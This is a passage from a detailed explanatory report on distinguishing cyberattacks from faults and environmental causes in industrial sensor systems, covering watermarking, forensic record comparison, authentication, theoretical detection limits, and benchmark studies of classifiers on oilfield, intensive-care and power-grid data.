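Another active test changes how the plant responds to its inputs. Suppose a valve can connect the tank to a second tank of the same size. In ten minutes, a surplus inflow of 1.5 cubic metres an hour raises the level by 167 mm if the valve is closed, or raises both levels by 83 mm if it is open. If the controller opens and closes the valve at secret times, an attacker who invents readings has to guess which rate applies. The probability of guessing ten random settings correctly is 1 in 1,024.

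Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2016), in *A Moving Target Approach for Identifying Malicious Sensors in Control Systems*, used this principle to locate false sensors. The plant and the defender share a secret seed, which a random number generator uses to choose the sequence of settings. The attacker may know every possible setting, but not their order. Without this secret, the defender can locate any q attacked sensors only if it could still work out the plant's state after removing any 2q sensors. The method aims to reduce that number to q. If any single sensor would be enough to determine the state, protection against two attacked sensors would take three sensors instead of five.

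The result depends on the attacker not seeing the live readings. In a plant without noise or control inputs, an attacker who saw them could multiply them all by the same factor, and the false readings would still follow every change in the dynamics. Weerakkody and Sinopoli exclude this case and leave it to future work. Their test identifies a sensor as "faulty or under attack", so it locates the problem without giving its cause. Readings with a constant bias could fail this test even though they would pass the watermark test.

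Changing the main process can make it harder to control, and a large plant may respond too slowly for frequent changes. Griffioen and colleagues therefore also propose attaching an extra system to the plant and changing only how the two are connected. The extra system could use waste heat from a chemical reaction, or an electrical circuit with variable resistors. Interference with the main plant also disturbs the extra system, and an attacker who does not know the current connection cannot easily falsify the extra system's readings to match. The original controller stays the same, so control performance does not suffer, but the plant needs more equipment and sensors. Another version adds a signal to the extra readings. This signal is almost zero in normal operation but becomes large and unpredictable when someone disturbs the plant, which makes it harder for the attacker to learn the connection.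 Griffioen and colleagues tested their designs in simulation.

### Following a reading through the records

Network and computer records can show whether a reading changed after it left the instrument. If a field recorder stored 800 mm and the packet on the network contained 900 mm, a worn sensor does not explain the difference. In January 2026, Ahsan and colleagues published a method that makes these comparisons for distributed energy resources, such as rooftop solar panels and household batteries. It uses files of field measurements, captured network packets, and logs from the program that manages the equipment.

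The method first traces a suspect measurement through the program, backwards to where the value entered and forwards to the commands it affected. An algorithm then simplifies the resulting dependency graph, which in the test program went from 57 nodes to 41. An analyst selects the part of the graph related to the incident, and software compares the records with 13 predefined patterns. Eight describe whether the three sources agree and whether the value is unusual, and the other five describe what happens to values inside the program. The method identifies unusual values using histograms of normal measurements from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Finally, the analyst judges the cause from the matching patterns.

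Ahsan and colleagues worked through five cases using a public program for managing energy resources. They made up the events to resemble real records. In a memory corruption attack, the attacker overwrites values inside the program after it has received the correct readings. The table gives the magnitude of one of the measured quantities.

| True cause | Magnitude in field file | Magnitude in packet and log | Values inside program | Conclusion |
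|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 1,972,302 | Same | As expected | Fault |
| False data on the network | 1,156,740 | 1,430,308 | As expected | False data |
| Memory corruption | Normal | Same | Unexpected reactive power | Memory corruption |
| Memory corruption | 1,243,590 | Same | Unexpected active power | Memory corruption |
| Fault, with the packet also altered | 1,972,302 | 1,896,739 | As expected | False data |

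The first two cases show the benefit of comparing sources. A faulty instrument could have produced the magnitude in the field file in both cases, but the value changed on its way to the program only in the second. In the fifth case, an attacker slightly altered a packet to disguise a fault, and the analysis wrongly blamed the attack for the whole failure. Investigating the network would have been justified because someone had falsified data, but the faulty equipment would have gone unrepaired.

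The researchers chose the cases and wrote the events, and the analyst's judgement is part of the method, so four correct answers out of five do not establish 80% accuracy. The researchers note that a larger set of recorded incidents would let them measure accuracy and F1, and they plan to build one with an industry partner.

A more basic weakness is that an attack can produce the pattern expected of a fault, which is an unusual value that agrees in all three sources. An attacker can do this by falsifying the reading at the instrument, before anything records it, or by altering the field file along with the packets. An ordinary software error could also change a value inside the program and look like memory corruption. Keeping copies of the records on a separate system makes them harder to alter, but does not help if the first record was already false.

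Suppose field files and packets disagree in 60% of attacks but only 1% of faults. A disagreement is then 60 times as likely in an attack as in a fault, while agreement is only about 2.5 times as likely in a fault as in an attack. Other records can be much weaker evidence. If a plant's security software reports a suspicious login on 80% of days with an attack and 30% of days without one, such a report on the day of the disagreement is only about 2.7 times as likely if there was an attack.

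### What authentication proves

Cryptographic authentication can reveal some changes made on the network. With a message authentication code, the sender calculates a short tag from the reading and a secret key, and the receiver uses the same key to check it. A digital signature works similarly, but the sender signs with a private key and the receiver checks with a public key. If the method is secure and the key is still secret, a valid tag or signature proves that the message came from a holder of the key and that nobody altered it in transit.

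A recorded message still has a valid authentication tag when an attacker resends it. To make replays detectable, the sender must include a counter or timestamp in the authenticated message, and the receiver must reject old values. Griffioen and colleagues add that authentication can require too much computation and that upgrading old equipment can be impractical.

Authentication cannot prove that a sensor's readings are accurate. A faulty sensor's wrong readings pass authentication just as correct ones do, and an attacker who controls the sensor's computer can use its key to authenticate false values. An attacker can also physically manipulate what the sensor detects. *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, warns of attacks that make sensors detect things that are not there or miss real ones.

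A valid tag can still lower the attack probability. Suppose 80% of attackers would alter readings on the network and 20% would interfere with the sensor itself. With the earlier prior weights of 2:5:5 for attack, fault and environment, a valid tag on a fresh message rules out the network attacks and lowers the attack probability from 17% to 4%. The probability would rise again if attackers learned about the tags and switched to interfering with sensors. An expired key or damaged data can also make a tag invalid, so an invalid tag does not prove an attack.

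Authentication and watermarks check different parts of a reading's route. If someone moves a level probe into a bucket of water, its readings still pass authentication but no longer show a watermark in the tank's inflow. The readings pass both tests if someone bends the probe's bracket so that it reads 50 mm too high, just as they would if the bracket had bent by accident.

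## When can an attack and a fault not be told apart?

A level probe with a bent bracket reads 50 mm too high whether someone bent it on purpose or by accident. If both causes would produce the same readings with the same probabilities, every likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability of an attack stays at its prior however long operators watch the probe. More readings help operators detect the error, but not attribute it to an attack or a fault.

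Statisticians call causes identifiable if they produce different distributions of data. Whether an attack and a fault are identifiable therefore depends on which data the operators have. Operators cannot tell from level readings whether a sensor's bracket was bent deliberately or by accident, but they might be able to tell from a record of who unlocked the cabinet.

An attack and a fault can also produce the same error with different probabilities. Suppose 3% of faults and 12% of attacks cause a steady offset of about 50 mm. The offset then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which turns prior odds of 1 to 20 into 1 to 5 and raises the attack probability from 5% to 17%. Further readings with the same offset leave it at 17% because they add no new information.

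### The lowest possible error rate

Most pairs of causes produce data that overlap only partly. The total variation distance, TV, measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If an attack and a fault are equally likely beforehand, no method can be wrong less often than this:

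lowest error rate = (1 − TV) / 2

Any method classifies some set S of observations as attacks and the rest as faults. It is wrong when an attack produces an observation outside S or a fault produces one inside it. With equal priors, its error rate is therefore ½[1 − (P(S | attack) − P(S | fault))]. The difference P(S | attack) − P(S | fault) cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of observations, so the error rate is at least (1 − TV)/2.

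For example, suppose the residual follows a normal distribution under both causes, but its average is one standard deviation higher under an attack. The best method puts the threshold halfway between the two averages and is wrong 31% of the time. Averaging four independent observations halves the noise, which puts the averages two standard deviations apart and cuts the error rate to 16%.

| Independent observations | Gap between the averages (standard deviations) | TV | Lowest error rate |
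|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.68 | 16% |
| 16 | 4 | 0.95 | 2.3% |

Successive sensor readings are seldom independent, so the error rate falls more slowly in practice than it would with independent readings. A sensor often reports faster than the conditions around it change, so a warm housing or a mistake in the model affects many readings in a row. Suppose such a shared error accounts for 80% of the variance in each residual. Using four readings instead of one then reduces the error rate only from 31% to 29%, and further readings with the same shared error cannot bring it below 28.8%.

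If the priors are unequal and only 5% of disagreements are attacks, a method that labels every disagreement a fault is wrong 5% of the time. With one observation from the example above, the best possible method is wrong 4.99% of the time and detects fewer than 1% of attacks. The observation can still change the attack probability, but it almost never raises it above 50%.

### False data that match a real state

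An attacker may also avoid creating any disagreement. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, examined the software that control rooms use to work out the state of a grid from its meters. In the simplified model they studied, the readings z depend on the state x through a known matrix H:

z = Hx + e

Here e is the meters' ordinary error. The software calculates the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the residual z − Hx̂ is too large. Its designers assumed that bad measurements would make the residual large.

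That assumption fails when the false changes are exactly those that a different state would have caused. If the state really moved by c, the readings would change by Hc. Adding Hc to the readings therefore moves the estimate to x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same residual as before, so no test of its size can reveal the change. The flow network described earlier had the same weakness when falsified flow and pressure readings together matched a possible state of the wells.

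*Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) states that such an attack generally requires changing several meters together, which takes a high level of coordination. But Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 1,122 meters and found that changing only ten was enough, in most cases, to give one chosen part of the state a chosen false value. They also showed that the match need not be perfect, because a small mismatch can hide among the errors that the software normally tolerates.

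These results assume a capable attacker. Liu and colleagues note that the attacker must know the grid's current configuration, which normally only control centres have. It changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns. Many of the meters are in protected substations, and experienced operators might notice something odd that the software missed. The simplified model also becomes inaccurate for large grids, which may limit the damage. These obstacles lower the prior probability of this kind of attack, but they don't enable the residual test to detect it.

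Attribution is difficult mainly because the operators see what looks like an ordinary change in the grid, so they see no anomaly to attribute. The competing explanation for an attack is therefore a real change in the grid rather than a sensor fault.

### How many false sensors a plant can tolerate

When the readings do disagree, a plant may still have too few sensors to show which are wrong. Suppose four sensors measure the level of the same tank. Two read 800 mm and two read 900 mm. If up to two sensors may be wrong, either pair could be the wrong one.

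*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proves a general version of this limit. A system is observable if its state can be worked out from its sensor readings over time. Recovering the state whenever up to q sensors give false readings requires the system to remain observable after any 2q sensors are removed.

Their proof constructs two attacks that produce the same readings. If two states of the plant, X and Y, differ in the readings of only 2q sensors, those sensors can be split into two groups of q. In state X, an attacker could make the first group read as it would in state Y. In state Y, an attacker could make the second group read as it would in state X. In both cases the first group shows Y and the second shows X, so nobody could tell from the readings which state was real or which group was false.

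Detecting an attack takes fewer sensors than correcting for it. According to *On Redundant Observability* (2018), a system that stays observable after losing any 2q of its sensors can detect attacks on up to 2q of them, but can correct for attacks on only q. To remain undetected, an attacker must manipulate at least 2q + 1 sensors. The table applies these limits to sensors that all measure the same level.

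| Sensors | False sensors that the system can always detect | False sensors that it can always locate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

The last column agrees with *Secure Estimation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles against Adversarial Cyber Attacks* (2016), which gives the maximum number of correctable errors for p measurements as ⌈p/2 − 1⌉. The half-brackets mean "round up".

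In a larger plant, the quantity that affects the fewest sensors limits how many false readings can be located. Even with 60 sensors, it could be impossible to locate one false reading at a tank whose level affects only two of them. A sensor elsewhere in the plant counts as affected if a change in the tank's level would eventually reach it. Fawzi and colleagues show that changing the plant's control law can sometimes help, because it alters how a disturbance spreads through the plant.

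The 2q condition describes what a system can guarantee against any attack when errors can be of any size and no other information is available. Operators facing two readings of 800 mm and two of 900 mm may know that the second pair shares a gateway, or that the tank's level could not have risen by 100 mm since the last reading. Either fact could break the tie. According to Weerakkody and Sinopoli, an attacker needs a model of the plant to create such a tie, so their method secretly changes the plant's behaviour.

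Even in a plant that meets the condition, the system can identify only which sensors are false, not why, because the mathematics is the same for accidental and malicious errors. Ordinary faults also count toward the number of false sensors the system can tolerate. With five level sensors, that number is two. If one sensor has already drifted, an attacker who falsifies two more leaves the correct sensors in the minority.

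### The highest confidence a system can guarantee

The results so far concern exact limits, where an attack either leaves a trace or does not. In *Enhancing sensor attack detection in supervisory control systems modeled by probabilistic automata*, Fahim, Oliveira and Meira-Góes (2025) calculate how strong the trace must be in discrete-event systems, which move between a limited number of states through events with known probabilities.

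One example is a self-driving car that follows a manually driven one at a distance of two units. At each step, the distance has a 10% chance of shrinking by one unit and a 10% chance of growing by one; otherwise it stays the same. When the distance is one, the controller forbids the car to move closer. The distance can then only grow or stay the same, and the probability that it grows rises to 0.1/0.9, or about 11%.

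An attacker who wants a collision waits until the distance is one, then inserts a false report that it has grown. The controller then takes the distance to be two again and lets the car advance. Because a distance of two is possible, a detector that looks only for impossible readings misses the attack. But this attacker sends the report every time, whereas a real increase would follow only 11% of the time, so the observed sequence is nine times as likely under the attack. With equal priors, the confidence that it is an attack is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9.

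Fahim and colleagues then look for the attack that is hardest to recognise. They build a graph of everything an attacker could do before the last moment at which the controller could still prevent a collision. The weight of each step is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The path with the lowest total weight is the attack that is hardest to recognise, and it sets the highest confidence, λ*, that the system can guarantee against all attacks in the graph. For the two cars, λ* is 0.9.

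Some systems have no such guarantee. If the graph contains a loop that makes the attack look more normal on each pass, an attacker can repeat the loop until the attack leaves a negligible statistical trace.

Fahim and colleagues describe the figure of 0.9 as "90% more likely", but it stands for a ratio of 9 to 1. If the probability that such a sequence came from an attack were 1% before considering the evidence, the evidence would raise it to just 8%. The guarantee also covers only attackers whose actions follow a fixed rule. An attacker who sent the false report at random half the time would reduce the ratio from 9 to 5. The ratio also compares an attack with normal operation, not with a fault. If a defective distance sensor produced the same false report as reliably as an attacker, the likelihood ratio between attack and fault would be 1, however high λ* was.

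### What hiding costs the attacker

An attacker who must imitate normal operation is still limited in what they can do, and an attack that nobody can detect may do little harm.

*On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) defines a hidden attack as one that leaves the detector's alarm rate unchanged. An attack that set off no alarms at all would stand out, because the usual false alarms would stop. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, a run of 500 readings without an alarm has a probability of about 0.004%. The reachable set contains every error that a hidden attack could create in the estimated state of the plant. The exact set is usually too hard to calculate, so Murguia and Ruths enclose it in a somewhat larger ellipsoid (a stretched sphere).

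Whether the set is finite depends on how the plant carries errors forward. For a single quantity, leaving out noise, the error changes at each reading as follows:

new error = F × old error − L × residual

F is the share of the old error that carries over to the next reading, and L is how strongly the estimate responds to the residual. The attacker can affect the estimate only through the residual, and the detector limits how large the residual can be without being noticed. If F is below 1, old errors fade as new ones are added, so the total error cannot exceed L × (largest undetected residual) / (1 − F).

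In the chemical reactor that Murguia and Ruths simulated to compare detectors, for example, F is 0.835 and L is 0.827 for the concentration of the product. With a chi-squared test set to 2% false alarms, a residual can reach about 3.16 without an alarm. An attacker who knew everything and controlled every sensor could therefore create a lasting error of about 0.827 × 3.16 / 0.165, or 15.9, in the model's units, compared with a typical error of about 1 in normal operation. CUSUM lowers the maximum lasting error to 12.4.

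The bound holds, but it allows an error 12 or 16 times the normal size. It helps only if the reactor can run safely with its concentration that far from the estimate, which the plant's engineers have to determine because the detector cannot.

Designers can tighten the bound by making the estimate respond less to the readings. In a second simulated system, with two state variables, Murguia and Ruths reduced the main response factor from 1.16 to 0.13 while keeping the effect of ordinary noise within a set limit. Their matrices imply that a constant hidden residual of one unit would then shift the estimate of the first variable by 0.43 instead of 3.5. A factor of zero would remove the attacker's influence, but only because the system would no longer use its sensor readings.

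In three situations, the bound gives little or no comfort.

**The plant does not correct itself.** A tank keeps whatever water it has gained or lost, so F is 1 and the formula has no finite limit. Suppose the estimate of the tank's level moves a tenth of the way towards each reading, and an attacker holds the residual at the 6 mm that CUSUM allows. The error grows by 0.6 mm a minute, or 36 mm an hour, and exceeds the 800 mm depth of the water within a day. Errors grow faster in an unstable plant, where F is above 1.

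**The operators watch only the alarm rate.** If 5% of readings normally raise an alarm, an attack can stay hidden by raising alarms at the same rate. Murguia and Ruths show that there is then no limit to how false the readings that raise alarms can be. They suggest also monitoring the average and variance of the residual. In their example with one sensor, this would keep 98% of residuals within about seven standard deviations, whereas the alarm threshold is at about two.

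**An attacker does not need to avoid an alarm.** Reachable sets bound the effects of attacks that look like normal operation, but an attack that looks like a fault can set off the alarm and still succeed if the operators blame the instrument. The harm then depends on how long they let the suspect sensor influence the process, which could be a long time because staff often keep a plant running while they arrange a repair.

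### Attackers who adapt

The calculations above assume that attackers don't change their behaviour, but they may avoid a clue once it has been published. A likelihood ratio for that clue based on older attacks would then be too high.

In the waterworks example, an abrupt onset had raised the probability of an attack to 36%. The operators then checked whether the trouble was confined to one gateway, which they expected in 70% of attacks, 5% of faults and 10% of environmental causes. Suppose attackers learn of this clue and change their methods so that only 5% of attacks show it.

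| Result of the gateway check | Attack probability if attackers ignore the clue | Attack probability if they avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Confined to one gateway | 87.5% | 33% |
| Not confined | 15% | 37% |

Both results stop being useful. Operators who kept using the old figures would be too quick to suspect an attack when a gateway breaks and too slow to suspect one in all other cases.

Some clues remain more useful than others once attackers know about them. A secret watermark still works if attackers know it exists but don't know the signal. Physical checks can force them to falsify readings from more sensors, which takes more access and time. An attacker must also make a reading wrong enough to achieve their purpose. Clues that are easy to avoid, such as an abrupt onset, are likely to become useless first. The danger is more than theoretical. Detectors have done no better than chance against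 coordinated attacks on medical sensors, and Aljumaily and colleagues included an attacker who knew the plant's model in their oilfield simulation.

Attackers can also choose a moment when genuine faults are common. Suppose storms cover 5% of the year but account for 25% of sensor faults. If attacks happen at random times, the fact that sensors disagree during a storm lowers the odds of an attack rather than a fault by a factor of five. If attackers wait for bad weather, so that half of all attacks happen in storms, the same fact doubles those odds. Whether a storm is evidence for or against an attack therefore depends on an assumption about the attacker that analysts cannot check using maintenance records. A storm may also disable some of the sensors that would have exposed the false readings.

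People can also fake evidence of an attack. A contractor who wanted to hide poor maintenance might alter a field file after a sensor failed, so that the file no longer matched the packets on the network. In the earlier example, such a mismatch occurred in 60% of attacks and 1% of faults. If people staged one in another 2% of faults, the likelihood ratio would drop from 60 to 20. Someone who wanted to stop production might even want operators to suspect an attack, because convincing false evidence could lead them to shut down the plant even if no sensor reading were false.

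## How accurate are the estimates when tested?

Three studies from August to November 2026 tested how well classifiers separate attacks from other causes. One used a simulated oilfield, another heart recordings from intensive care, and the third data from two power-grid testbeds. All three report some high scores, but the scores fall, sometimes almost to the level of guessing, when a classifier is tested at a new site, against a knowledgeable attacker or on a recording not used in its training.

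### A simulated oilfield

In the oilfield simulation of Aljumaily and colleagues, 15 instruments on four wells report through three gateways. Each episode covers 72 hours, with a reading every ten minutes. Valve changes, brief shutdowns and changing weather can occur in any episode, so a change in the readings does not necessarily mean they are false. In 70% of episodes, a fault, the environment or an attack also makes some readings false partway through, and the cause persists until the end.

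| Cause | Share of episodes | Sensors affected | Forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 30% | None | None |
| Fault | 25% | One (in 85% of faults) or two | Drift, stuck value, step, gain error, noise bursts |
| Environment | 22% | Two to eight | Heat, dust or both |
| Attack | 23% | Several on one gateway (in 70% of attacks) or one | Bias, ramp, replay, scaling, offsetting changes that keep the total flow right |

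The classifier uses gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. It classifies readings in six-hour windows, each starting an hour after the last. Its 382 features include the size of the residuals, how closely they follow the weather, and whether a sensor's noise repeats. The researchers trained it on 800 episodes and tested it on 500 others.

Its macro-F1 was 0.818, and classifiers trained for two other simulated sites did equally well. That score excludes windows in which the attack or other cause had begun but its effect was still less than 1.5 times the sensor's noise. The researchers excluded them because no method could identify the cause from them. However, an operator cannot tell which windows to exclude, and including every window lowers the score to 0.723.

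The classifier was best at recognising normal operation, with an F1 of 0.97, followed by attacks (0.82), environmental causes (0.81) and faults (0.67). It labelled 16% of fault windows as attacks and another 19% as normal, and it labelled 14% of attack windows as faults. The next table gives recall for each type of fault and attack, averaged over the three sites. A window counts as correct if the classifier assigned it the right cause, whether or not it could identify the type.

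| Type of fault | Recall | Type of attack | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | 1.00 | Offsetting changes | 1.00 |
| Noise bursts | 0.54 | Replay | 0.95 |
| Gain error | 0.53 | Scaling | 0.76 |
| Drift | 0.48 | Bias | 0.70 |
| Step | 0.48 | Ramp | 0.57 |

The classifier identified the right cause in only about half of the windows with drift or a ramp attack, which look alike by design. Offsetting changes were easy to classify because they break the pressure relations at individual wells, as in the earlier flow network. Recall for stuck values was perfect, but none of the simulated attacks held a reading constant, so the classifier never had to distinguish a stuck sensor from an attacker who sends one value repeatedly, as attackers did on the SWaT testbed.

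### What the oilfield classifier relied on

The researchers also retrained the classifier with some of its features missing. These scores are again averages over the three sites.

| Features | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All | 0.818 |
| Physical relations as the only process model | 0.820 |
| Learned predictions of each sensor as the only process model | 0.768 |
| No process model, only the raw readings | 0.579 |
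| All except links with the weather | 0.797 |
| All except signs of instrument health | 0.797 |
| All except the search for repeated noise | 0.805 |
| All except sensor-isolation and gateway patterns | 0.811 |

The physical relations matter most. A classifier given only the raw readings scores 0.24 lower, and adding the learned predictions to the physical relations makes no measurable difference. This is encouraging for plants with well-understood processes, because engineers can write down the relations and fit them to data from normal operation, without any examples of attacks.

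The small contribution of the gateway patterns is surprising, because most of the simulated attacks affect several sensors on one gateway, and in the waterworks example the gateway clue raised the attack probability more than any other clue. This is probably because the clues overlap. The residuals already show which sensors are wrong, so the classifier can partly reconstruct the gateway pattern from them. Removing a clue measures only what it adds to the others, which can be very little even if the clue would be informative alone.

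Calibration was fairly good, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.029 and 0.036 before recalibration. Recalibrating on separate episodes lowered it to 0.021 at one site but raised it to 0.042 and 0.064 at the others. These figures cover only the first-ranked cause, which is probably "normal" in most windows. Aljumaily and colleagues do not report a separate calibration error for attack probabilities when an alarm is raised, which is when an operator would most want to rely on them.

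### Attribution at the alarm and six hours later

An alarm sounds when two successive windows look abnormal enough. The researchers compared the cause that the classifier ranked first when the alarm sounded with the cause that had the highest average probability over the next six hours.

| Cause | Detected | Median delay before the alarm | Correct at the alarm | Correct six hours later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
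| Fault | 91% | 7.3 hours | 74% | 79% |
| Environment | 96% | 8.2 hours | 81% | 86% |
| Attack | 100% | 1.7 hours | 42% | 73% |

The classifier attributes attacks worst because it detects them fastest. After 1.7 hours, most of a six-hour window still consists of readings from before the attack, and the little evidence of the attack resembles a fault. Six hours later, the whole window can fall within the attack. Results for attacks were similar at the other two sites, ranging from 35% to 45% at the alarm and from 68% to 77% six hours later.

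Someone who acted on the first answer would therefore treat 58% of attacks as faults or weather. Larger errors helped only to a limited extent. When the researchers scaled the errors from a quarter to four times their usual size, the share of attacks that the classifier both detected and attributed correctly rose from 17% to 55%.

Searching for repeated noise improved the classifier's average score over all windows, as the earlier table shows, but made attribution at the alarm worse. In a stress test with 100 replay attacks, the classifier correctly attributed 38% at the alarm with this feature and 53% without it. Aljumaily and colleagues suggest that the feature needs a window made up mostly of replayed readings, but they did not test this. Developers who choose features by their average score could therefore make the first judgement, at the alarm, worse without noticing.

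### A new site and a better attacker

When the researchers moved the classifier unchanged to a new simulated site with different wells, a warmer climate and noisier instruments, its macro-F1 fell to 0.15, and it raised a false alarm about every two days. It labelled every alarm an attack, so its perfect record of attributing attacks is no evidence that it could tell them from sensor failures.

Refitting the process model to the new site restored macro-F1 to 0.83 and cut false alarms to about one a month, without retraining the classifier. The refit used 60 normal episodes (180 days of readings), and a real plant would have to be confident that those days contained no attacks or faults. Recovering accuracy is also easier in a simulation, because every simulated site obeys equations of the same form. The researchers warn that real sites will not.

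The most capable attacker in the study knew the process model and altered seven sensors together so that nearly all the residuals stayed small. The classifier detected a deviation in 45% of these episodes, compared with about 8% expected by chance, but attributed it to an attack in only 2%. It probably detected the deviations because the attacker ignored the delay between a change in flow and the resulting change in temperature. An attacker who also modelled that delay would presumably be harder to detect.

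The 2% is in line with the theoretical limits for falsified readings that match the physics. But it may also have occurred because the researchers kept this attack out of the training data, so the classifier had no examples to learn from. One set of 100 episodes cannot show how much each reason contributed.

### Heart monitors in intensive care

In a hospital, a real change in the patient corresponds to a real change in the process. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, 2026) used 627 intensive-care recordings in which a monitor had sounded an alarm for a dangerous heart rhythm. Each recording contains both an ECG, which records the heart's electrical activity, and a PPG, which measures the pulse optically. Experts had judged 231 of the alarms true and 396 false.

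The researchers cut the recordings into ten-second windows and inserted attacks into 1,173 clean ones. The attacks included replays, drifts, biases, spikes and stuck values. The researchers had the original heart signal in every case, so they could check exactly what each attack changed.

They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to distinguish between attacks, faults and genuine patient events. In the main test, the attacks affected only the PPG.

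| True cause | F1 | Share called an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.97 | Nearly all |
| Fault | 0.67 | 40% |
| Patient event | 0.04 | 77% |

The classifier recognised only two of the 92 patient events. A hospital that dismissed alarms whenever the classifier attributed them to an attack would dismiss most genuine emergencies.

The F1 for attacks is high largely because most of the test windows were attacks. There were 6,392 attack windows, 92 patient-event windows and roughly 660 fault windows, so a rule that labelled every window an attack would have scored about 0.94. Likelihood ratios better show how much an "attack" label should raise the probability of an attack. Even if the classifier labelled every attack correctly, an attack would be only 2.5 times as likely as a fault to be labelled "attack", and only 1.3 times as likely as a patient event. Those ratios would barely change a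 realistic prior.

The inserted attacks came before the monitor's alarm and the patient events came after it, so the classifier might have learned to tell them apart by their position relative to the alarm. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins therefore repeated the test with attacks inserted after the alarm, and the classifier still labelled 87 of the 92 events as attacks. Cutting the training events into more windows, with a new one starting every second, raised the F1 for events to 0.22, so a shortage of examples explains part of the problem. But the extra windows came from the same patients, and the experiment does not show how much a larger collection of real events would help.

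The fault category contained both windows with visible signal defects and windows in which the monitor had sounded a false alarm although the signal looked clean. When the researchers made these false alarms a separate category, the classifier recognised none of them.

#### Attacks that keep the two signals consistent

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins also tested detection alone, using six general-purpose detectors and a specialised check of whether each heartbeat in the ECG produces a pulse in the PPG. They compared each attacked window with its clean original.

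| Attack | AUROC of the six detectors |
|---|---|
| Unrelated changes to both signals | 0.78–0.89 |
| Replay in the PPG alone | 0.49–0.55 |
| The same earlier moment replayed in both signals | 0.50–0.55 |
| Both signals sped up or slowed down together | 0.49–0.54 |

The detectors did little better than chance against coordinated replay. They did no better when the attacker replayed only the PPG and left the ECG intact, so coordination does not explain the failure. The specialised check also struggled, because the replay lasts about two seconds and beat timing varies too much within a ten-second window for such a short mismatch to stand out. All the detectors analysed one window at a time, so they could not search a patient's earlier readings for the same noise. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins describe the failure as a limitation of current detectors, so methods that use longer histories or authentication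 may do better.

#### An agreement rule that gives an attacker a veto

Comparing two sensors can also help an attacker if the system acts only when the sensors agree. One test compared a simple monitor that uses the ECG alone with another that sounds an alarm only if the ECG and PPG show the same problem. Requiring agreement reduced alarms in normal windows from 15% to 3.7%, but the monitor also missed more real emergencies. Its detection rate for dangerously slow heartbeats was 56%, compared with 85% for the ECG alone.

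An attacker who controlled only the PPG could hardly create a false alarm under this rule, but could suppress a real one. In recordings with true alarms, replaying the PPG suppressed 38% of the alarms that the agreement monitor would otherwise have raised, and coordinated replay suppressed 48%. These percentages are rough because they come from only 47 original windows and from research monitors rather than commercial ones. Whatever the exact percentages, a single sensor can block an alarm under any rule that requires every sensor to agree.

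### Two power-grid datasets

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins had only the signals, but a power company may also have network traffic and computer logs. In *Stop Early, Stay Simple*, Rashid, Hira and colleagues (2026) studied how many such sources a system should check before it identifies a cause. They used their benchmark, ActiGrid, to compare a learned strategy for choosing sources with simpler rules on two public datasets.

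| | MSU/ORNL | TU Delft |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 78,377 samples in 15 files | 5,838 one-second windows from 79 runs |
| Evidence | Measurements at four relays, plus logs | Electrical measurements, computer resource use and network traffic |
| Causes | Normal, fault or maintenance, three kinds of attack | Normal, fault, four kinds of attack |
| Main test set | Three whole files | 16 whole runs |
| Best average macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

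The MSU/ORNL data are named after Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the TU Delft data after a Dutch university. Guessing causes at random, in proportion to how often each occurs, would score about 0.20 on the MSU/ORNL data and 0.17 on the TU Delft data. No model in the study scored above 0.45 on the MSU/ORNL data, even with all 128 features.

The datasets pose different problems, so the scores of 0.44 and 0.93 do not show that one classifier is twice as good at recognising false readings. Two of the TU Delft attacks, network reconnaissance and exhausting a computer's resources, do not require falsifying a sensor. A classifier that read only the network traffic scored 0.87. Labels on individual packets also determined which windows counted as network attacks, so the classifier's evidence and the correct answers came partly from the same source. The result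 supports using network records, but it is weaker evidence of what an operator could infer from readings alone. In the MSU/ORNL data, only data injection is a sensor attack. The other attacks trip equipment remotely or change relay settings.

Rashid and colleagues are cautious about explaining the low MSU/ORNL scores. The data-injection attacks are designed to imitate faults, which makes those two labels hard to separate. Every file contains the same 37 scenarios, so holding out a file tests a method on a new recording but not on a new kind of event. The researchers did not determine how much each of these features affects the scores, and they use the dataset only to compare methods.

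Probabilities can also be reasonably well calibrated even when the system seldom has enough evidence to identify the less common causes. For one of the study's neural networks, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on MSU/ORNL from 0.163 to 0.059, but networks of this design scored only about 0.39 in macro-F1.

The learned strategy did not justify its complexity. A simple rule that stopped reading sources once the classifier was confident enough did about as well on TU Delft, and fixed sets of sources did better on MSU/ORNL. The strategy was also vulnerable to corrupted evidence. On TU Delft, its macro-F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.40 when the researchers replaced the first source it read with zeros. They did not test the simpler rules this way.

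### Test data that the classifier has almost seen

Older studies of the MSU/ORNL data reported far better results. The dataset dates from 2014, when *Machine Learning for Power System Disturbance and Cyber-attack Discrimination* explored whether machine learning could help operators recognise attacks intended to deceive them. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) examined five earlier studies that reported scores of 0.89 to 0.94, some for accuracy and others for macro-F1. All five studies took both training and test rows from every file.

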